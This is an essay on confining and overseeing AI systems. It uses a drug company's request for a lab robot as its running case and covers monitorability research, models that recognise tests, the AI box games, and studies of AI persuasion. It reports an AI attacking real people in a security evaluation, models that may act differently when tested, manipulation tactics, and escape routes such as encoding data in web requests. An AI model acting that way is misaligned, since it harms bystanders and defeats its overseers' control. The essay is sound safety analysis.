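Written reasoning is easier to read, but models are relying on it less. AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that allow monitors to catch misbehaving models are weakening, some faster than expected. One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any working. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A model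 that can do this could presumably also decide why it wants a robot without writing the reason down. Recent models are also better at leaving out particular content when told to, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. This difficulty gives some support to Goertzel's view that deceivers slip up.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gave the decline of written reasoning as one reason his team at Anthropic changed direction. The team studies the internal activity of models. It used to aim at a full account of their mechanisms, and now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Tools that translate internal activity into text are now good enough that Anthropic runs monitors based on them in production, but the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

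Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar move away from complete reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Neel Nanda, a member of the team, is even more cautious about what the field can deliver. According to a course outline from MAIA, an AI safety group at MIT, he thinks interpretability will never reliably catch deceptive AI and should be one layer of defence among several.

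Such a tool would be most useful to the drug company if the AI were thinking about a forbidden use of the robot when it asked for access. Finding the honest reason in the readout would prove little, because a misaligned AI may also want the study finished. If the AI had not yet thought of a forbidden use, the tool could not detect one.

### Models that recognise tests

An AI planning a treacherous turn has to judge when its operators are testing it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. This leaves testers with few examples of how the model behaves when the idea has not occurred to it. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

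The 96% figure measures only suspicion of a test, which is different from deceiving the testers. A student who knows they are taking an exam may still write exactly what they believe. To deceive the testers, an AI would have to act differently because of its suspicion, in order to mislead them about how it behaves elsewhere.

There is less evidence about how evaluation awareness affects behaviour. In its own audit, Anthropic used interpretability tools to score transcripts from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness, where 6 or more meant that the awareness was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objected that the company gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour. An operator would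 need that information, because the choice might be a harmless remark that a scenario looks artificial, or it might be a decision not to ask for something the model would otherwise have requested.

AISI had the same difficulty in tests of two other Anthropic models, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Neither spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but AISI could not rule out that they behaved differently because they knew they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that by October 2026 AISI and Anthropic disagreed over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the tests.

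An AI that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. During a security evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated too, and gave invalid justifications. This is the reverse of a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves better because it suspects a test. Such beliefs can be false. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Järviniemi and colleagues recommended that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

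### Asking for reasons, offering less and refusing

The drug company can ask the AI why it wants the robot and have a chemist check whether the existing data really leave the forty compounds tied. If the compounds are not tied, the AI is either mistaken or lying, and neither supports connecting it to the robot. If they are tied, the company has confirmed that the AI understands the study, which it would expect of any capable AI, whatever its aims.

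Asking the AI how it would behave is less useful. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Questioning can also do damage if developers use it to correct a model. *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of December 2025*, a research digest, reports that interrogation can teach models to lie. The company should probably check the answers against the facts and avoid rewarding the AI for how satisfying they sound.

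The company can test what the AI is willing to give up by offering a weaker substitute. The robot could run a fixed list of steps that a chemist has approved, and the AI would receive only the results. This would delay an honest AI somewhat, but it would deny control of the arm to an AI that wanted it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 90% of honest AIs and 60% of misaligned ones would accept. Starting from the 12% that followed the original request, a rejection would raise the probability of misalignment to about 36%, and an acceptance would lower it to about 8%. A rejection would not prove misalignment, because each round of tests in this study depends on the one before, and an honest AI might object to a fixed list for that reason. It should then be able to name the rounds that would suffer. A patient misaligned AI would accept the offer, but the company would get its measurements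 without giving the AI control of the robot.

If the company refuses outright, it can watch what the AI does next. An honest AI would probably carry on with the data it has and explain how uncertain its ranking is. It would be a bad sign if its answers got worse, if it gave a new reason for wanting the same connection, or if it asked another member of staff without mentioning the refusal. None of these responses is conclusive. An honest AI may ask again because it has learned something relevant, and an AI that suspects the refusal is a test may accept it gracefully for that reason. The company could refuse a few low-stakes requests at random to learn how its AI normally responds, which would cost much less than doing the kidney study without the robot.

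## The AI box experiments

Consent is the premise that someone who can grant an AI access to an instrument would do so. Arguments about whether a confined AI could talk people into such things often go back to a game between two people. One plays the AI, the other plays the gatekeeper, and they exchange typed messages. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper agrees to release the AI.

### A bet about persuasion

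The game grew out of an argument that Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, often had. People asked him why developers couldn't keep an AI on sealed hardware, with one line of communication to its programmers, until they were sure it was safe. He would answer that an AI much smarter than its keepers would persuade them to let it out. The people who asked found this hard to believe, because they couldn't think of any words that would make them abandon a firm decision.

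In the essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), Yudkowsky recalled finally offering to test the point. He would play the AI, and his opponent could resolve in advance to believe anything. Yudkowsky would pay $10 if the opponent kept him in the box for the whole conversation. Nathan Russell accepted in March 2002 and let him out. David McFadzean, better known in the same circle, remembered Russell's defeat but did not regard it as proof. He played for $20 in July and also let the AI out.

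In *AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) announced both results on SL4, a mailing list about superhuman intelligence. In a message the next day, he explained that the game was meant to prove several people wrong. They planned to build an AI and release it only once it had convinced them that it was friendly, and they were sure that nothing it said could convince them against their will.

### The protocol

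The first two games had no agreed rules except secrecy and a minimum length of two hours. Yudkowsky wrote a fuller protocol after the second game, and added that he had kept to the AI player's side of it voluntarily in both. Its main rules are these:

- The players talk by text for at least two hours. The AI player cannot lose before then except by conceding, and the game may run longer if the gatekeeper keeps talking.
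- The AI player may lie and manipulate, but may not offer or threaten anything outside the game. The only real stake is the sum the AI player pays if the gatekeeper holds out.
- The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking someone into typing the words of release does not count.
- There is one gatekeeper, who has both the ability and the authority to release the AI and may not consult friends during the game.
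- The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or for none, argue illogically, or drop out of character.
- Neither player reveals anything except the outcome, unless both agree to.

The AI player also decides most of the facts of the fictional world. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say it has provided one, and within the game the cure exists. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed. If the gatekeeper inspects the AI's source code, the AI player describes what the inspection finds. These rules let an ordinary person stand in for a machine that could do such things, but they also prevent the gatekeeper from checking anything. The drug company, by contrast, can have one of its chemists find out whether the forty compounds really are tied.

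The gatekeeper does not have to care about any of this, and can accept the cure and still refuse to release the AI. Michael Wiik, a member of the mailing list, objected that the AI player might lie even about agreeing to the rules. Yudkowsky replied that the AI player cannot cheat without the gatekeeper's consent, because the gatekeeper settles all disputes and is the one who announces a release.

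In theory, the gatekeeper should win every time by typing "no" for two hours. Yudkowsky did not intend the contest to be fair. He wrote that if the AI player turned out to have no chance, that would be a legitimate answer to the question of whether an AI could persuade a person to release it.

### Larger stakes and other players

After the first two results, people began offering Yudkowsky thousands of dollars to play. The payment was now reversed, so the gatekeeper would pay if the AI got out. Yudkowsky was tempted by the money, although these challengers seemed curious rather than sincerely convinced that they could hold out against a superhuman AI. He checked that they could afford to lose and played three more games. He won the first and lost the next two, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. He has said only that his method involved no clever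 trick and that he "just did it the hard way".

Five games are too few to show that gatekeepers resist better when more money is at stake. If the stakes made no difference and Yudkowsky, who played the AI, was going to lose two of the five games, both losses would fall among the last three 30% of the time. The later gatekeepers also held different beliefs from the earlier ones.

Justin Corwin played far more games than Yudkowsky. He played the AI in 26, according to LessWrong's reference entry *AI Boxing (Containment)*. His games had no time limit, and he approached his opponents himself, whereas Yudkowsky's had come to him. Many of Corwin's gatekeepers released the AI, but not all. One LessWrong reader recalled what seems to be the same series, but warned that the memory was "extremely fallible". As the reader remembered it, the only person to refuse was a Christian fundamentalist who thought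 the whole field of artificial intelligence immoral and would not discuss the matter past a certain point.

Tuxedage, a member of LessWrong, has written the fullest accounts by a single player. He lost his first game as the AI in January 2013. In September he played as the gatekeeper against Fjoelsvider, and instead of waiting for time to run out, he persuaded Fjoelsvider to stay in the box and concede. He then played the AI against SoundLogic, who had won every earlier game as a gatekeeper, for $20 plus another $40 if the AI got out, and SoundLogic let him out. Tuxedage had tightened the rules for this game so that the gatekeeper could not browse other websites or reply to everything with a single letter. The gatekeeper from his January game read the transcript and confirmed that nobody had broken the rules.

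SoundLogic had put Tuxedage's chance of winning at 1%, and raised it to 10% after hearing about Tuxedage's earlier games. When readers asked afterwards whether he stood by his decision to release the AI, SoundLogic was unsure at first and later said he did not. He said he had gone through a phase of wanting to let the AI out. In a real laboratory, someone who regretted the release after such a phase might be too late to reverse it.

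Tuxedage then chose the two highest bidders among his new challengers and lost to both. Each paid $300 to play and would have paid $750 in total if Tuxedage had won. Tuxedage explains in *AI Box Experiment Update #3* that the first, Alexei, asked to change the rules so that the gatekeeper, not the AI player, decided the facts of the fictional world. Alexei held out for two and a half hours. He had begun by writing that it was "not that hard to say no", but afterwards thought he would have lost under the original rules. The second gatekeeper, who stayed anonymous, played for five hours and used some deception. This gatekeeper had put the AI's chance of winning below 1% and wanted to prove that beating it was trivial, but came away believing the opposite.

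pinkgothic (2015), in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, published a transcript, which hardly anyone else has done. pinkgothic played the AI without expecting to win, against a gatekeeper who had put the chance of losing at 0%. The gatekeeper released the AI after two hours and 32 minutes. The agreed limit was two and a half hours, and pinkgothic had told him at the start that the AI would lose if it was still in the box by then. He later remarked that he had not thought to check the clock. Yudkowsky's rules let a game continue while the gatekeeper keeps talking, so the result probably stands, but a glance at the time could have reversed it.

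*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (datawitch, 2024) describes a 2024 game between a software engineer and a housemate called Ra, with no money at stake. datawitch, the gatekeeper, had at first dismissed the challenge as a waste of time, believing it was impossible to lose. They played by text from separate rooms for about four hours before datawitch gave in, and datawitch writes that part of them "still can't believe it".

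Gatekeepers have also won games that drew less attention. lessdazed played the AI against Normal_Anomaly for 50 LessWrong reputation points and stayed in the box. The players then halved the wager because the outcome had depended on details they had not specified. Double, in *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection*, describes playing DaemonicSigil for no money, with a witness present. Double had prepared one threat, which failed almost immediately, and eventually forfeited. A reader pointed out that a real gatekeeper would have responded by walking away and asking for the AI to be shut down, which the rules forbid.

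| AI player | Gatekeeper | Year | Stakes | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | 2002 | $10 | AI |
| Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | 2002 | $20 | AI |
| Yudkowsky | three unnamed people | 2002–2008 | thousands of dollars offered | AI once, gatekeeper twice |
| Justin Corwin | 26 people he approached | probably 2002 | not stated | AI in many games, not all |
| lessdazed | Normal_Anomaly | undated | 50 reputation points, later halved | gatekeeper |
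| Tuxedage | Leotal (MixedNuts) | 2013 | not stated | gatekeeper |
| Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | 2013 | none stated | gatekeeper |
| Tuxedage | SoundLogic | 2013 | $20, plus $40 for an AI win | AI |
| Tuxedage | Alexei | 2013 | $300, or $750 in all for an AI win | gatekeeper |
| Tuxedage | anonymous | 2013 | $300, or $750 in all for an AI win | gatekeeper |
| pinkgothic | Tarwedge | 2015 | none stated | AI |
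| Ra | datawitch | 2024 | none | AI |
| Double | DaemonicSigil | undated | none | gatekeeper |

### Why the record gives no success rate

Excluding Corwin's series, the AI player won six of the fourteen games in the table. Similarly, *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* says the AI seemed to win "about half the time" and describes this as surprising. The estimate should not be taken as a success rate, because these are only the games that somebody chose to write about.

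Gatekeeper wins may go unreported because a gatekeeper who refuses for two hours has less to tell than one who gives in. Under datawitch's post, one reader who had "predictably" won as a gatekeeper wondered how many others had never mentioned their wins. If there were a hypothetical 30 more such games, the AI's record would be six wins in 44, or about 14%. Some AI wins also go unreported. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage told a reader that, as far as he knew, only he and Yudkowsky had won as the AI, out of a great many games. A reply to the post told him about another win. His own final tally of three wins and three losses also includes more wins than he wrote up.

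Repeated attempts make the problem worse. DaemonicSigil guessed that Double's threat would have worked on 15% of LessWrong's members. A player with a 15% chance of winning each game has about a 62% chance of winning at least one game in six, and could then publish that win. Double advised readers that even a mediocre strategy will win eventually, but decided against playing six more games.

The same caution applies to gatekeepers who were certain they would win. SoundLogic's defeat doesn't refute his 1% estimate of losing, because if a hundred people who gave that estimate all played, one of them should lose on average even if they were all correct. The losses count most heavily against people who said that losing was impossible, as datawitch did, because a single loss refutes that claim. This was the claim Yudkowsky set out to test. After his own narrow win, Alexei sensibly concluded that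 being unable to think of a persuasive argument is a terrible way to estimate how likely you are to be persuaded.

### Criticisms and replies

Yudkowsky sometimes called the game an experiment, but he wrote that the results are "strictly anecdotal evidence". He left readers to decide, based on their own philosophy of science, whether anecdotes are better than nothing.

The secrecy of the conversations has attracted the most complaints. When a member of the mailing list asked to see them, Yudkowsky answered that he did not want everyone reading them and saying, "Oh, well, I wouldn't have been convinced by that." People who do not know what happened to the gatekeeper find it harder to believe that they would be immune. This reasoning is partly fair, since a different gatekeeper would have faced different arguments. Pinkgothic's published transcript also drew the reaction he predicted. In the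 highest-rated comment, a reader said they would never have done what that gatekeeper did. But the same reader thought the transcript showed very convincingly what would happen with a real boxed AI, and another reader complained that secrecy only made Yudkowsky look like a magician.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from ruling out less interesting explanations. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a discussion that Byzantine Laser started on a role-playing game's forum, a scientist doubted that the games had happened at all, since the two players could have been one person with two accounts. Another participant knew some of the people involved and thought them sincere, but agreed that somebody ought to do the experiment properly and publish it. A commenter on datawitch's post suggested that the AI player might have persuaded the gatekeeper only to *say* that the AI got out, and proposed that a trusted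 third party read each conversation and report a few facts about it, such as whether there was a bribe. Tuxedage had already arranged something similar.

Publishing the transcript has its own drawback, however, because it can change how the participants behave. datawitch said things to Ra that were too private to post, and thought the conversation would have gone differently without an expectation of privacy. A gatekeeper who knew that thousands of people would read the transcript would also have a stronger reason to hold out.

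The players were mostly self-selected. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing and could not imagine losing. This was suitable for testing their confidence, but the results are little evidence of how anyone else would do. Such people may be unusually stubborn or unusually unprepared. Many were also interested in AI risk and willing to take strange arguments seriously, which a security officer at a drug company might not be. Corwin's games are the main exception because he approached his subjects, though he still chose whom to approach.

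Some gatekeepers may have given in for social reasons. They often belonged to the same small community as the AI player, and many of its members wanted the public to worry more about AI, so a gatekeeper might let the AI win for the publicity. Hal Finney, a member of the SL4 mailing list, noticed this problem in July 2002 and asked why the gatekeepers had wanted to keep the AI in the box in the first place. He proposed that other people question gatekeepers in public before the game, so that readers could judge how committed they were. Yudkowsky called this a very interesting point and promised to suggest it next time.

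Betting is another way to show commitment. Under datawitch's post, one reader offered to act as gatekeeper and bet $10,000 against an AI player's $1,000, or up to ten times those amounts, and a second reader offered similar odds. At ten to one, an AI player with a better than one in eleven chance of winning would profit on average. The first reader predicted that nobody would accept. If nobody did, that suggests few people trust their ability to beat someone with a lot to lose, though it may also reflect a reluctance to risk $1,000 on a game.

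A gatekeeper in the game also knows that releasing the AI endangers nobody. One critic of datawitch's account could not see how letting a housemate out of an imaginary box indicates what anyone would do with a dangerous machine. datawitch accepted that the stakes were lower but thought the gatekeeper's task was easier in other ways. The gatekeeper has to hold out for only a couple of hours, while someone guarding a real AI would have to do so every working day, and the AI player cannot escape through a technical flaw. These differences do not exactly offset each other, and datawitch claimed only that the AI's wins were weak evidence. People behave differently when they think a danger is real, so someone who released the AI in the game would probably be less willing to release a real one in the same two hours.

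Finally, a person plays the part of the superintelligence. If an ordinary person can sometimes persuade a gatekeeper to release the AI, a more persuasive machine should succeed at least as often, other things being equal, but a person's failure does not show that the machine would fail. This helps Yudkowsky's case, but it also means that any number of gatekeeper wins would be only weak evidence against it. Evidence from AI systems themselves is better suited to the question, and controlled studies have measured how persuasive they are.

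People in both discussions also raised an objection based on prisons. Prisoners talk to guards all the time but very rarely talk their way out, because no single guard can release them and the institution punishes guards who try. Someone on the role-playing forum noted that prison therapists spend hours with inmates and never carry the keys. The protocol deliberately removes these protections by having the gatekeeper decide alone.

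### Connecting the robot would not count

One clause in the protocol matters more for requests for instruments than any of the results. Under this clause, the AI player does not win if the gatekeeper accepts a complex blueprint for a nanomanufacturing device, which would build things at the scale of molecules, or allows "input-only access" to the internet that can send arbitrary requests for web pages. Yudkowsky chose these examples because a real AI could obviously use them to get loose. A request for a web page includes an address, and the AI could write information into that address to send messages out through a connection meant only for reading.

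Under these rules, the drug company's head of research could connect the AI to the robot, then to the internet, and still win the game.

The clause makes sense for the claim Yudkowsky was testing, because someone who says no words could make them release an AI isn't proved wrong by accepting a blueprint from it. But it means the games test only full release, not whether a gatekeeper would grant access to instruments. It probably also discourages AI players from asking for instruments, since a player with two hours to win gains nothing from the robot unless it leads to release.

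An AI win is indirect evidence that the gatekeeper would grant a request for instruments, since someone who agrees to release the AI entirely would presumably have approved a pipetting robot. A gatekeeper win, however, provides almost no evidence that the same person would refuse the robot, because they may have rejected every plea for freedom without ever having to consider a modest request with a good reason attached.

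The circumstances of a real grant also differ from those of the game. The gatekeeper knows that the other player wants something and that the whole task is to withhold it. The person who signs the laboratory's equipment form may have no such warning. A cure for cancer offered in the game is only text, whereas the company would get real measurements from the robot and save three and a half months. These differences should make a grant easier to obtain than a release. But the company can also take a week to think, consult people who have never spoken to the AI, and test what it says, and the protocol doesn't let a gatekeeper really do any of these.

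One person who played the AI for two hours and twenty minutes lost the game but obtained access to the medical databases of 500 American hospitals, continuous video from people's phones, and the release of medical nanobots into the atmosphere. The gatekeeper kept going away to check suggestions with other people, which made the AI player complain of feeling trapped in a bureaucracy, and engineers in the story inspected the nanobots before anyone released them. The player recognised that this would amount to escape in real life, but it was a loss under Yudkowsky's rules. Another player, whose AI was damaged and had no electrical power, met with more caution and could not persuade a gatekeeper to let out even the AI's unpowered fragments. Approving imaginary requests had no real consequences, so neither game shows what a company would do, but the first shows how much a gatekeeper can give away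 while keeping the AI in its box.

Anders Sandberg had made the same point as a joke in July 2002. He proposed on the mailing list to run the game as a role-playing scenario with a committee of gatekeepers, and worried that his own gaming group would make it too easy. In its last session, the group had accepted a proposal from a superhuman character with a bad reputation, and he advised never taking advanced devices from unfamiliar superintelligences. A participant in the later role-playing forum discussion put the point more plainly, noting that "freeing" an AI didn't have to mean letting it out of its box. People could run a program for it on a connected computer, build something it had designed, or follow advice that seemed harmless.

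### Variants that would test more

Yudkowsky suggested several variants. In some, the AI must convince a whole committee or a majority of it. In another, one gatekeeper plays all the members. In a more elaborate version, every member can physically free the AI but is allowed to do so only if the committee agrees. The AI can speak secretly to any member, who may then report the conversation to the others truthfully or falsely. This version is closer than the original game to a company with several gatekeepers, one of whom could act without permission. The extra safety from having several gatekeepers depends on how independently they judge.

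The variant closest to a request for an instrument also lets the AI player win by tricking the gatekeeper into accepting a "Trojan Horse gift". A third person reads the conversation and decides whether this has happened. Yudkowsky warned that such games would take much longer and that he did not have the time. When Sandberg proposed his role-play, Yudkowsky thought it should probably let the AI escape this way. He asked Sandberg to report any result as role-play, because players would expect both sides to have a reasonable chance, which the experiment did not guarantee.

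Nobody seems to have published a run of either the committee or the Trojan Horse variant. The closest is a game from another forum that one player described. Dice determined the AI's ethics and a series of crises, for which the AI offered solutions. Gatekeepers lost points if they left a crisis unsolved and many more if they freed an AI whose goals they opposed. Once they had accepted a certain number of solutions, the AI could free itself. These rules recreate the pressure on a real company, which loses something by refusing help as well as by accepting it. The player did not report how the games turned out.

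Even a well-run Trojan Horse game would test two of the four premises together. For the AI to win, the gatekeeper has to accept the gift (consent) and the judge has to believe that the AI could use it to escape (conversion). If the gatekeeper connected the robot but the judge thought it harmless, the game would count as a loss for the AI even though it had received everything it asked for. To separate the two premises, the organisers would have to record each grant separately from the judge's verdict.

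Language models could play the AI's part, and people have tried this informally. In one attempt, from October 2025, someone gave a model the role of a confined AI that wanted to speed up the spread of AI technology. In another, a model declined to play the human, saying that acting out manipulation is not genuine safety research. Neither attempt produced evidence about what gatekeepers will agree to. A larger experiment could give the AI the same instructions in games with hundreds of gatekeepers and keep every transcript, so that unreported games would no longer distort the record. The experimenters could assign some gatekeepers an AI that asks for release and others an AI that asks for two weeks with a robot, and count how many agree to each request.

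## Evidence that AI systems can persuade people

A person played the AI in the AI box games, but researchers have also run controlled experiments in which tens of thousands of people talked to a language model that was trying to change their minds. Most of these experiments concern political opinions or quiz answers. They measure how much people's opinions or answers change, and often compare this with the effect of human persuaders, but few involve asking participants to approve anything.

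### True reasons, false claims and manipulation

The research AI could persuade the head of research to connect the robot by giving true reasons. It could point out that the data on file are not enough to distinguish between the forty compounds and that the robot would finish the tests in two weeks. A chemist would confirm both points, and the head of research would agree.

The AI could also falsely claim, for example, that two old test results contradict each other and that somebody must repeat the tests. Or it could manipulate the head of research by saying, after months of friendly conversations, that nobody else at the company understands the study and that patients will lose their kidneys for every week of delay.

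*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately gets around a person's ability to reason, by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. It treats deception as a form of manipulation. Rational persuasion, by contrast, offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and is open about its goal.

A misaligned AI that gives only true reasons for wanting the robot fits neither definition neatly, because it leaves out the reason it cares about most. Fact-checking protects the company against false claims, and staff can learn to notice flattery, but neither precaution reveals what the AI has left out.

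### Quiz answers and paid persuaders

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared a language model with people who earned money for persuading. In their main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Of these, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader, and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. On each question, the persuader had to argue for either the right or the wrong answer, assigned at random. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a human or an AI and might not be helpful.

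| Persuader | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude helped people more than the human persuaders did when it argued for the right answer, and misled them more when it argued for the wrong one. Arguments for wrong answers lowered people's accuracy by about 15 percentage points when they came from Claude and about 8 when they came from a human. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was about as persuasive overall as the human persuaders from the main experiment but, like Claude, it was better than they were at promoting wrong answers.

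Claude's lead over the human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by roughly one point with each quiz question. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. People who stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed its advice less often afterwards, 60.5% of the time compared with 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference.

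This helps a company that checks what its AI tells it, because an AI caught making a false claim would probably lose some of its influence. But it also gives a misaligned AI a reason to rely on true claims, which lost little or none of their persuasiveness over the ten questions.

### Debates and political opinions

An AI that has worked with the same people for months knows a lot about them, which might make it more persuasive. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 900 people, who debated topics such as school uniforms for about ten minutes against either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

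When GPT-4 had these personal details, people debating it had 81% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent's side than people debating a human who lacked them. Put another way, when the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time. Without the details, GPT-4 had no statistically significant advantage over a human.

The paper originally concluded that the details made GPT-4 more persuasive. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that conclusion in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The corrected p-value for the direct comparison between GPT-4 with and without the details was 0.07 instead of 0.04, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. GPT-4 with the details still beat human debaters, but the study does not establish that the details were the reason.

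A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found that giving a model information about the person it was talking to made it only slightly more persuasive. In the study, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about a political issue and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. The researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. The personal information added less than half a point on average.

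Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to the listener's own moral values were less persuasive than those given the simple instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

Fact-checking rated 81% of these claims accurate overall, but for one version of GPT-4o the figure fell from 78% to 62% when its instructions emphasised facts. The inaccuracies look more like a by-product of making so many claims than the reason people were persuaded, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

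If this carries over to the drug company, the research AI's most effective approach would also be its least suspicious. The company set up the AI to supply relevant facts, and a long, well-supported case for the robot is what a good research assistant should produce.

### Expert persuaders

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled conflicting studies that compared models with people, and found that much of the variation in their results depended on context. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against much stronger human competition: professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the political issues, had weeks to prepare and could win £1,000. The comparison group had a neutral chat with an AI.

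| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, on a scale of 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 14 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their improvement in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

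The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Human persuaders were also more persuasive when they made more claims.

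People were about as likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up whether a small or large share of the partner's claims were false. False claims were also about as persuasive as true ones.

The drug company could use the same restriction by requiring the AI to make its case for the robot in 50 words and giving a chemist a day to check it. This should remove most of the advantage the AI gets from volume. But an AI that argues only as well as a champion debater is still persuasive, and the case for the robot fits easily into 50 words.

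### From opinions to actions

Connecting the robot requires someone to act, and a change of opinion does not always lead to action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured changes in both opinion and action. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, an AI tried to persuade people to sign a real petition by entering their name and email address on a separate website. The comparison group talked to an AI about something neutral. The persuasive conversations, which lasted seven minutes on average, raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

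The approaches that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Focusing on facts about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign, though it still added 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and mixing all the strategies added 23.7.

An exploratory analysis in the same study found that opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who already did. A gatekeeper at the drug company is more like a supporter, since the head of research already wants the kidney study finished. The AI may only have to turn that general approval into a signature, perhaps by offering to fill in the equipment form. Signing a petition carries little risk, however, and someone who would sign one after seven minutes might take much longer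 over a decision that could get them fired.

Donations give a slightly firmer test of persuasion, though the stakes in this case were small. In the study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had previously raised funds for the charity raised it by about 7 pence.

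Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, also tested the company's own model, Gemini 3 Pro, on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model had a hidden goal, such as getting people to favour a particular investment. One group talked to a version told to use manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and false urgency. Another group talked to a version that had the goal but no such instructions, and was told not to deceive. A comparison group read cards that argued for the same choice.

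In conversations about public policy, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of responses from the version told to use them and in 8.8% from the other version. Both versions did better than the cards at getting people to sign a policy petition and to stake bonus money on an investment plan, but the differences between the two versions on these measures were not statistically significant. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success. Effects were strongest in finance and weakest in health, so a test about investments may be a poor guide to persuasion in a laboratory.

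*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) reports a similar pattern from a trial with 233 people making financial and emotional decisions. An AI given only a hidden objective swayed them about as well as one given established psychological tactics. A company that trained its staff to listen for threats and flattery could therefore miss much of what persuades them.

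### Persuading someone to grant access

Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, came closest to testing whether people would grant an AI access. They gave 120 people four decisions to make with the help of an AI, which had a hidden goal in two of them. In one decision, a coding agent was helping the participant set up a website, and the hidden goal was to get permission to read and change everything in the participant's home folder, far more than the job required. The other decisions were about hiring, investing and business strategy.

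Across the four decisions, the AI with a hidden goal got the outcome it sought 65.4% of the time. The size of its influence is unknown because the study had no group that decided without an AI, and some people might have picked the weaker job candidate or granted the wider access anyway.

Some participants had help from a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation and privately warned them when it detected manipulation, but could not block anything. With a warden, the first AI's success rate fell to 30.4%, and in the decision about file access it fell by 39 percentage points. The warden was a weaker model than the AI it watched, which is encouraging for a company that has no other model as capable as the one it is confining.

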